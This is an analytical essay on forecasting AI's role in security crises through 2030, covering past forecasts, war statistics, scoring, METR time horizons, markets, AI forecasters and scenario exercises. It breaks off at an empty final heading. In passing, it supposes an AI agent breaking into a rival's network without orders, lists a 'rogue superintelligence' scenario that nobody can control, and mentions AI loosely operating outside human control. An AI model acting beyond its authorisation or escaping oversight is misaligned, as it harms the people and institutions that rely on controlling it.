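*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was the first widely read attempt to forecast how criminals, terrorists and states would misuse AI. It grew out of a 2017 workshop and had contributors from 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI. They considered threats that were already possible or could plausibly become so within about five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, and to create new ones, including automated hacking, convincing fake videos and attacks with drones or other robots.

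By early 2023, when the five years were up, criminals had used cloned voices for fraud, and someone had released a fake video of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, though it fooled few people. Attackers were not yet using AI to hack many organisations at once. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 closely matches the threats described in the report, but it came about two and a half years after the period ended. Armed forces have been the main users of AI-guided drones, and the imagined attack in which a terrorist hides a bomb in a cleaning robot has not happened.

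The report was therefore right about the kinds of threat but too early about some of the most serious. It can't be scored more precisely because its contributors gave no probabilities. When they called an attack plausible within five years, they could have meant a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

In autumn 2021, the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH asked 30 experts to rate how ready 12 military technologies would be in 2030 and 2040, and how each would affect nuclear arms races, nuclear crises and the protection of civilians (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, *Negative Multiplicity*, 2022). The 12 included AI for weapons, for cyber operations, for information warfare, and for intelligence and command.

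The experts expected all 12 to be usable on the battlefield in the United States, Russia and China by 2040. Several uses of AI had already appeared in the wars in Ukraine and Iran by 2026. This is consistent with the forecast, but the 2040 deadline was too distant to give governments much warning.

Their forecasts of AI's effects are still largely untested. They expected AI for weapons, cyber operations and information warfare to make things worse on all three counts. They thought AI for intelligence and command would make a nuclear crisis less dangerous by giving leaders a clearer picture, but would weaken the protection of civilians. The mistaken strike on the school in Minab is consistent with the forecast about civilians, although AI was only one of its reported causes. No US–Russian or US–Chinese crisis since 2021 has been serious enough to test the forecast about nuclear crises, and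 many of the nuclear specialists surveyed in 2026 feared that AI would instead give leaders a false warning.

Earlier forecasts of military technology have a better record than forecasts of AI progress. Favaro and colleagues cite a review of studies from the 1990s that looked ahead to 2020. It rated their accuracy as fairly high, but lower for technologies that gather and process information, as AI does, than for those with mainly physical effects. They also cite another review, which found that experts had predicted AI progress poorly.

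The third set of forecasts, published in September 2022 in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues), had both probabilities and deadlines. A team of Metaculus's most accurate forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network (the kind of AI behind today's models) an essential part of its nuclear command systems before 2028, and a 15% chance that China would.

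In those forecasts, the event counts only if credible public reports confirm it by 2038. One forecaster thought the United States had a 60% chance of doing this and that the public would then have a 35% chance of finding out, which gives 21%. For China, the figures were 70% and 15%, which give about 11%. China therefore got the lower forecast even though the forecaster thought it was more likely to use AI in this way. There has been no public confirmation for either country, and the answer may still be secret at the end of 2030.

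The same team gave a 19% chance of an air or naval incident between US and Chinese forces with military casualties before 2028. None has become public as of December 2026. If the forecast was right and the risk was the same every month, there was about an 85% chance of no incident by now. Even if the true chance for the whole period was 50%, there was a 57% chance of no incident by now. Four years without a known incident are therefore very weak evidence on whether the forecast was good or far too low.

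### Too little capability and too much harm?

These cases suggest that experts underestimate what AI will be able to do but overestimate how soon it will cause serious harm. The first claim has much more support. It held in Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament, the virology test and the Millennium Prize question, and LEAP's experts also made forecasts that were far too low for a test of hard programming problems.

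Some of that support comes from a bias, because forecasts that AI beats early are settled before the rest. If forecasters expect AI to pass ten tests in 2030, and it passes three in 2026, those three forecasts already look like underestimates. The other seven remain open, and AI might fail several of those tests in 2030. The virology, programming and Millennium Prize forecasts all became news because AI reached the milestones earlier than predicted. Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament's questions about test scores avoid this bias because they had fixed dates, and those forecasts were also too low.

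The programming result also looks less dramatic when examined closely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five of only 15 problems, as a reader points out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's account. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one.

In the laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated how much AI could help people with hands-on work by a factor of about five, which shows that experts don't always expect too little from AI. Hands-on ability also matters more for a biological attack than the knowledge measured by written tests, so forecasters' record of underestimating AI on those tests is a poor reason to raise every estimate of danger.

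The claim that experts overestimate harm rests mainly on the 2024 elections, the laboratory trial and the timing of the 2018 report. People gave probabilities that can be compared with a result only for the laboratory trial, which measured laboratory skill rather than harm. Warnings can also prevent what they predict, as when a company adds safeguards because researchers have described an attack.

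There are also two counterexamples here, which show that trouble from AI can come sooner than specialists expect, though neither was a catastrophe. The number of new software flaws in 2026 has far exceeded security specialists' mid-year forecast. The typical US practitioner surveyed that summer doubted that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but under a loose definition, the break-in at Hugging Face was already an example.

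Superforecasters were worse than experts at predicting AI test scores and better at predicting the result of the laboratory trial. A tendency to expect little change may explain both results, since it produces forecasts that are too low when AI improves quickly but closer to the truth when AI has little effect. On this thin evidence, their forecasts deserve less weight on how capable AI will be in 2030 and more on what people will manage to do with it.

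Nobody has shown that people with a good record on short-term questions are also right about catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either side's mind. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about AI about as much as everyone else, so their record gives no reason to trust one side over the other.

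## Why rare security events are hard to forecast

Even well-calibrated forecasters would struggle to predict major security events, because these events are rare, vary enormously in size and often have disputed causes. Training can reduce overconfidence, which explains some forecasting mistakes, but it does not remove these difficulties. AI makes the task harder because it is changing faster than the record of such events can grow.

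### How the definition changes the answer

A simple model shows how much the definition matters. Suppose major security events start at an average rate of r a year, and AI plays a significant role in a share s of them. Over T years, the expected number of events with a significant role for AI is r × s × T, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rsT), where e is about 2.718.

| Major events a year (r) | Share in which AI plays a significant role (s) | Chance of at least one, 2027 to 2030 |
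|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 45% |

Two analysts could agree on every fact about the past ten years and still choose different rows. They might disagree about whether NotPetya was a major event. They might also disagree about whether AI's part in the opening attack on Iran was enough for a significant role, or whether that would require evidence that AI changed the war's result.

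War statistics give some idea of how often major security events occur. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) finds that a new war between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths began every 1.91 years on average from 1823 to 2003, or about 0.52 a year. Only a quarter of those wars killed 26,625 soldiers or more, and from 1940 onwards a war of that size began every 12.8 years on average. At that rate, the chance of a new one within four years is about 27%. If "major" means a war that large, the probability that AI plays a significant role in one over those four years can't exceed about 27%, even if AI plays such a role in every war of that size.

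The model assumes that events are independent, but one crisis can set off another. For example, a state might attack a neighbour while a war elsewhere keeps the neighbour's allies busy. When events cluster, the chance of at least one is lower for the same average number of events. In the table's first row, if the events involving AI always came in pairs, there would be half as many separate occasions and the chance would fall from 33% to 18%. The chance could instead be higher if each crisis made governments more careful for a few years, because events would then be more evenly spaced.

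Assuming constant rates is even less realistic. AI's share will probably rise as armed forces and hackers use it more. If r stays at 1 while s rises by 10 percentage points a year, from 10% in 2027 to 40% in 2030, the chance of at least one event is 63%. AI could also raise r by causing crises that would not otherwise happen.

### What one outcome can show

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of an event by the end of 2030 and another gives 60%. These are their Brier scores, for which lower is better:

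| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Whatever happens, one forecast will score much better than the other, but it may be the worse forecast. If the true chance was 30%, the 20% forecast was closer and would have the better (lower) score on average, 0.22 against 0.30, but it would still score worse 30% of the time.

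A single outcome gives some evidence about which forecaster is right. Someone who initially considered the two equally likely to be right should be 75% confident in the second if the event happens, and 67% confident in the first if it doesn't. But disagreements about rare events often involve lower probabilities. If the forecasts were 10% and 20%, four years without an event would raise that person's confidence in the lower forecast only from 50% to 53%.

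Distinguishing a true crisis rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 70 independent occasions on which a crisis could have broken out. This assumes a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the 10% rate and an 80% chance of detecting the 20% rate. Over 70 occasions, the lower rate produces 7 crises on average and the higher rate produces 14, but chance could easily result in 10 crises at the lower rate or 11 at the higher. If each four-year period counts as one occasion, collecting 70 of them takes 280 years.

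Asking about many countries or many kinds of crisis provides more chances to test forecasters, but the outcomes are not independent. A war between the United States and China could settle dozens of questions at once, and forecasters who got them all right might have been right only about whether that war would happen.

Some forecasts can't be scored. In *Exploring the Future Operating Environment*, a 2024 paper for a US think tank, Dear gives a 60% chance that the world will see more progress by 2035 than in all of human history so far. The number shows how confident Dear is, but there is no agreed measure of progress to check the forecast against.

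### Why a quiet period is weak evidence

Unlike many things people measure, the sizes of wars do not stay close to an average. The 95 wars in Clauset's data range from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to more than 16.6 million in the Second World War. Statisticians call such data heavy-tailed because extreme cases are far more common than on a bell curve.

The sizes of wars with more than about 7,000 deaths fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−1.53). The probability of a war with at least x deaths is then proportional to x^(−0.53), so wars with at least 100,000 deaths, for example, are about 30% as common as wars with at least 10,000.

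Clauset illustrates this with an imaginary United States in which people's heights follow a power law but have the same average as today. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A random sample of a few hundred people would probably give an average that was much too low.

The same problem affects claims about the "long peace", the decades since the Second World War in which large wars have been less common. There were 19 wars of at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003. Clauset tested whether chance could explain the change. He kept the actual starting dates of all 95 wars and gave each a size drawn at random from the historical record. In this test, 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and peaceful as the real one. The pattern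 would have to continue for roughly another 100 years to be statistically significant.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, cites Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who concluded that the gaps between armed conflicts are so long that a few decades of relative peace are not evidence of a trend. The review adds that the theoretical average size of a war may be infinite. In practice, this means a single new war could be deadlier than all earlier wars combined, though no war can kill more people than exist.

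Other researchers find a decline, but the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Dividing deaths by the world's population nearly always produces a decline because the population has grown so much. Clauset objects that this assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no evidence of a decline in the raw figures for 1816 to 2007 but cites other work that shows a downward trend.

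Large wars are so rare that Clauset's test could easily miss a real change in the risk of war, so it doesn't show that the risk has stayed the same. Clauset acknowledges substantial evidence that alliances, trade and democracy make war less likely, but concludes that any change since 1945 can't have been dramatic. Even a change too small for the test to detect could matter to a forecaster. The chance of a large war starting within four years is 48% at the rate before 1940 and 27% at the rate since, and the data can't show which is closer to today's risk.

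Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in a century, or a bit over 2% in four years. Nuclear weapons could make that figure too low or too high. No one has used them in a war since 1945, but that record is hard to interpret because, as Pruet and colleagues note, the early Cold War included "harrowing close calls" and a great deal of luck.

The record for modern AI is much shorter. ChatGPT appeared only four years ago, and apart from the disputed case of Iran, AI hasn't clearly played a significant role in a global security event since. But if such events happen at a rate of 0.3 a year, which gives a 70% chance of at least one over the next four years, there would still have been a 30% chance of none in the last four. At a rate of 0.1 a year, that chance would have been 67%, so the lack of a clear case favours the lower rate by only about two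 to one. If AI-related crises are as heavy-tailed as wars, the small incidents so far are also a poor guide to how bad a large one could be.

### Whether past rates still apply

Past rates of crises help forecasters only if the causes of crises stay roughly the same. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and submarines that navies expected to stay hidden for decades could become easy to find. None of the security leaders they interviewed was confident that they could predict AI's effects.

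People who expect rapid change often cite METR's measurements of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours for public models.

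Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in horizons over four years. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 10,000-fold, to roughly 140 years of full-time work. If they double every seven months, which is closer to the pace from 2019 to 2025, they will grow about 116-fold, to a year and a half.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group considers METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

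There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks an explosion in AI progress after that is far from inevitable. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

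The growth rate of METR's time horizons is easier to estimate than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but if the human times are consistently too long or too short, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

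Equal growth in AI time horizons doesn't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Even specialists have trouble judging their own forecasts on this measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes predicting in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours, which includes new tasks, is close to the original prediction.

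Test results may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Horizons that doubled every 3.6 months would close that 33-fold gap in about 18 months. For 2030, it matters more whether performance in real work is improving that fast. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied, but four months at one company is a very short record.

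Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also gives some reason to doubt that the fast growth is general. It found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) separates the invention of AI methods from product development, people's decisions to use the products and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they still expect fast progress in AI, with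 people and organisations as the main bottleneck.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology. It also cites a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The essay's predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies.

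Slow adoption of AI limits its effects on security less than its effects on the economy. Thousands of staff have to change how they work before AI makes a hospital system more productive, but one small group can use AI in a cyberattack. Slow adoption can even increase the danger if defenders adopt AI more slowly than attackers.

The argument is more convincing for armed forces. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well forces absorb it. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, about nine years before US forces used the system in the war with Iran.

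Estimates for 2030 depend heavily on the pace of AI progress, as LEAP's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress show. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, but their *Guide* calls the social effects of AI three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", even if AI itself stops improving.

### Warnings that change what happens

Unlike a storm forecast, a warning about a security crisis can affect whether the event happens, because a government that finds it convincing may act on it. If the warning leads to better defences and the crisis never comes, the forecaster will seem to have been wrong.

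Suppose a forecaster gives ten warnings, each about a crisis with a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts. Governments respond to eight of them and cut the risk in each case to 10%. On average, there will be 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6 crises instead of 4, so the warnings prevent 2.4. But someone who checks the record will see that events with a stated chance of 40% happened only 16% of the time, and may conclude that the forecaster exaggerates.

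The forecaster could give 16% from the start by allowing for how governments usually respond. But a government that believes the published forecast may decide not to act, which would raise the risk back to 40% and make the forecast too low.

The year 2000 computer bug shows how hard it is to tell a prevented disaster from an exaggerated one. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts warned that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people took this as proof that the repairs had worked. Others pointed to countries that had done much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least some of the spending was unnecessary. It is similarly unclear whether the emergency fixes for PHP in October 2026 prevented a disaster or whether the danger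 was exaggerated.

Warnings can also make a crisis more likely. If analysts wrongly tell a government that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI, the government may respond with preparations that the rival mistakes for the start of an attack.

### When secrecy leaves the answer unsettled

Forecasters lack much of the most useful evidence. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of its study of the company, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers, while Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Publishing all the evidence would not have settled the matter, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained unsure how to interpret much of it. Armed forces are usually more secretive than companies, so outsiders know even less about military AI.

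The cause of a security event can stay in dispute long after governments have responded to it. In February 1898 the US battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour, killing about 260 people. A US naval inquiry blamed a mine, and the United States went to war with Spain that April. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire inside the ship was the more likely cause. A forecasting question in 1898 about whether Spain would attack an American warship might have been resolved as yes, even though the attack probably never happened.

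Forecasts about AI could be resolved wrongly in both directions, because investigators may miss AI's role in an event or blame AI wrongly. If there is an average of one major event a year and AI plays a significant role in 10% of them, four years bring an average of 0.4 events in which AI mattered and 3.6 in which it didn't. If investigators publicly establish AI's role in 40% of the first group and wrongly blame AI in 5% of the second, people will attribute an average of 0.16 + 0.18, or 0.34, events to AI. The chance of at least one attributed event is 29%, close to the 33% chance that AI actually plays a significant role in at least one. But more than half of the attributions would be mistaken, so a forecaster could score well while being wrong about what AI had done.

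Mistakes of this kind can be systematic. A government that ordered an attack could claim that an AI system had malfunctioned, and a commander could blame software for a bad decision. A company facing lawsuits has reason to play down what its model did. The victim's intelligence services may know the truth but keep quiet to protect their sources.

People who write forecasting questions have to decide in advance how to resolve them if the evidence is still disputed. If they count only officially confirmed cases, a secret event is recorded as a "no", which rewards forecasters who gave low probabilities. If they accept credible news reports, they catch more real cases but also more false ones. They can allow extra years for evidence to emerge, but this helps only if someone eventually releases it.

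## Methods that try to narrow the uncertainty

Forecasters can ask more precise questions and combine the answers better, but they can't change the fact that security crises are rare and governments are secretive. AI systems can now do much of the work of writing questions and combining forecasts, and they match top human forecasters on questions that are resolved within months. Neither people nor AI systems have a proven record of predicting rare events several years away.

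### Breaking the question into parts

Crowds are good at assigning probabilities to specific near-term events but struggle with the big questions that matter to policymakers, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). Foretell, a project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to connect near-term forecasts to those big questions. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) started with three scenarios for the next five years, which differed in the level of US–China tension and the state of the AI industry. They split each scenario into near-term predictors, chose at least one measurable figure for each predictor and asked a crowd to forecast those figures. If most forecasts point towards one scenario, that scenario becomes more plausible.

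CSET's *Crowd performance analysis* offers early evidence that crowds might be good at spotting when a trend is about to change. It covers only 16 questions with known answers, which is too few to show how reliably crowds can do this.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, Foretell's successor, asks about specific attacks and policies. As of December 2025, its crowd gave a 5% chance that a Russian government cyberattack on energy or transport in a NATO country would cause physical damage or casualties within 18 months. It gave a 1% chance of China invading, blockading or attacking Taiwan's main island within six months. If that risk stays at 1% every six months, the risk over four years is about 8%. But the published 1% could be rounded from a figure between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the four-year risk between 4% and 11%. Neither question requires AI to be involved.

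The same approach works for the question "Will AI play a significant role in a major cyber crisis by the end of 2030?" The probabilities here are invented to show the method.

| Question | What would settle it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will a cyberattack cause serious disruption in several countries by the end of 2030? | Power, payments, hospitals or transport fail for at least 48 hours in two or more countries, and their governments confirm an attack | 60% |
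| 2. If so, will it become an international crisis? | Within a year, at least three governments respond with sanctions, expulsions of diplomats or force | 50% |
| 3. If so, will investigators find that AI did essential work? | By the end of 2032, a government agency or two independent security companies publish evidence that AI found the flaw, ran the intrusion or spread the attack | 50% |
| 4. If so, would the attack have been much smaller without AI? | Most of a panel of five specialists, chosen in advance, judge that it would have done less than half the damage or not happened | 40% |

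The chance that all four answers are yes is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. Each estimate after the first has to assume that the earlier answers were yes. Someone who thinks of ordinary cyberattacks when answering question 3 will probably give too low an estimate, because an attack big enough to cause a crisis is more likely to have needed AI.

Small errors in the four probabilities also compound. If all four are 10 percentage points higher, the result is 12.6%, and if all four are 10 points lower, it is 2.4%.

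A bigger problem is that the four questions describe only one route to a crisis. An AI agent could break into a rival's military network without orders (say 4%). Governments could mistake a failed software update for an attack during a military stand-off (2%). Thousands of AI-run thefts could cause bank runs in several countries without any 48-hour failure (3%). If these three routes and the original one are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 14%, more than twice the original 6%. Question 3 also excludes attacks in which AI's role stays secret.

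Adding routes can also push the answer too high, as splitting AI risk into 24 questions probably did in the MIT study. A sensible check is to estimate the whole question directly and, if the two answers differ a lot, look for the reason.

### Averages, track records and markets

Averaging several people's forecasts is the simplest way to improve on a typical one. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%. If it happens, their Brier scores average 0.53, while their average forecast of 30% scores 0.49 (lower is better). If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.13, while the 30% forecast scores 0.09. The gain is 0.04 either way because it depends only on how far apart the two forecasts are. Averaging therefore does not correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as expecting AI to improve too slowly.

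Giving more weight to forecasters with good records can help further. Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten best bots together scored 0.26 points below the professionals, while all 274 bots together scored 12.08 points below. But Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on about 200 other questions in its spring tournament, and there is no comparable record of AI crises by which to pick forecasters.

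A good forecasting record on one subject may also be a poor guide to accuracy on another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Weighting people by their accuracy on world politics would therefore have favoured superforecasters, one of the groups that did worst on AI.

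Prediction markets weight forecasters by how much money they are willing to risk. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. The thesis calls markets the most accurate source of calibrated probabilities. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this for US interest-rate decisions, where it says the company's superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

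Markets work less well for distant events because bets tie up money. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, they should pay at most 100 / 1.04^4, or about 85 cents, for a share that is certain to pay a dollar in four years. The market could then show a 15% chance of a crisis in 2030 even if every trader knew it wouldn't happen. Some markets pay interest on bets to reduce this problem. Catastrophes create another, since people who bet on a world war may doubt they could collect their winnings.

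Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* complains that traders also look for gaps between a question's wording and its obvious meaning. A market on whether AI "played a significant role" would have many such gaps.

### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions concern data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always answers 50% would score 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI system. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special tuning score just over 61.

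The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this difference becomes less reliable over time, and promises a new round with human forecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and had little chance to update their forecasts, and that teams usually do better.

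Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. The bots trailed the professionals by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson reports that by summer 2026 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

It's less clear how much of this skill is independent of human forecasts. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives its participants the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the results up to 11 August and found that none of the 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), the probabilities from four AI agents correlated almost perfectly with the betting market's (0.97 to 0.99). An AI system that follows a good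 market will be accurate, but it has nothing comparable to follow on an AI crisis in 2030.

AI traders seem to have found some mispriced markets. Astral Codex Ten describes a company founder who reported using AI to turn $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits. Speed probably helped, since an AI system can check hundreds of markets a week.

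Without access to news, AI does much worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six older models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search. The four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 from using the overall frequency as the forecast for every question. These results are weak evidence about current systems, which read hundreds of web pages before answering.

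### Why short-term skill may not carry over

The errors that matter most for rare events have little effect on standard scores. If the true chance of a crisis is 1% and a forecaster says 3%, the error adds an average of (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004, to the Brier score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports scores on market questions of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system that spring. That gap is 50 times as large as the amount added by mistaking a 1% risk for a 3% one. A system could therefore rank near the top of ForecastBench and still be badly wrong about the chance of catastrophes.

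Long-term forecasts also depend on whether today's trends continue, and more capable models can be worse at judging this. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models data on the early growth of simulated epidemics that public-health measures later brought under control. More capable models gave worse forecasts, mainly because they set the top of their range too high. When growth was linear before a similar drop, more capable models did better.

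The same happened with real data on measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962, where more capable models gave better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 16 to 20 weeks ahead. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but still followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high. Scoring the forecasts only on yes-or-no questions hid the problem. Software flaws and AI time horizons are also growing fast, so an AI forecast for 2030 could go wrong in the same way if either trend slows.

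People and AI systems have both struggled to forecast AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published a solution in September. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a war would be if the United States tightened its chip controls. Alexander reports that experts expect gradual improvement but still think AI systems are worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

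AI forecasts are still useful for exploring the question because they are cheap. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes. For a few hundred dollars, an analyst could test dozens of versions of the cyber question and see which definitions change the answer most.

### Scenarios and crisis exercises

Scenarios help people find possibilities that a list of questions might leave out. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, builds the workshop's scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are near the front.

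| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI stall | About as capable as today, but easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious precipice | Advanced and mostly controllable, but below human level overall | Economic upheaval and people gradually losing influence |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
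| Rogue superintelligence | At least one that nobody can control | Human extinction |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose their five scenarios to illustrate neglected risks, and asked participants to consider what would follow if each one happened. Three of the five involve superintelligence, but that share isn't an estimate of its probability. The Council on Foreign Relations' four world orders work similarly. A scenario can still improve a forecast by revealing a route to a security event that forecasters had overlooked, such as a war that starts because one government fears another is about to build superintelligence.

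Exercises go further by making people act out a crisis, which can expose problems that nobody would notice on paper. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that began in China. It revealed confusion over which agencies were in charge. The exercise had not shown that a pandemic was likely, and many of the weaknesses it found remained when Covid-19 arrived months later.

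There is little evidence on how well such methods work. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reviewed more than 100 books and articles and found that most forecasting research is about other subjects, such as weather and the demand for goods. Vivid scenarios may make an event seem more likely than it is, so it makes sense to record probabilities both before and after an exercise.

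### Signs that should change the estimate

A forecast for 2030 should change as evidence arrives. These developments would be informative:

| Development | Effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to shut down an essential service in several countries for days | Up sharply |
| An AI agent breaks into a rival government's network without orders | Up |
| The share of published software flaws that attackers exploit rises well above 1.4% | Up |
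| A fake video or intelligence report changes a government's decision in a crisis | Up |
| Novices with newer AI models do much better in a repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial | Up, for biological attacks |
| Software maintainers fix AI-found flaws faster than new reports arrive | Down |
| The United States and China agree on how to report and investigate AI accidents | Down |
| METR's time horizons go back to doubling every seven months or more | Down |

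How much a warning sign should change an estimate depends on how much more often the sign appears before a crisis than at other times. Suppose the current estimate is 20%, and a sign would appear 40% of the time before a crisis but 20% of the time otherwise. The estimate should rise to 33% if the sign appears and fall to about 16% if it doesn't. Many people raise their estimate after bad news but forget to lower it when the bad news doesn't come.

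Some signs are ambiguous. More reports of AI-run attacks could mean that attackers are using AI more or that investigators are getting better at recognising it. Restrictions on new models could reduce the risk, but a government might also impose them because it has seen something alarming. It helps to write down what each sign would mean before anyone has a reason to explain it away.

### Whether forecasts help people decide

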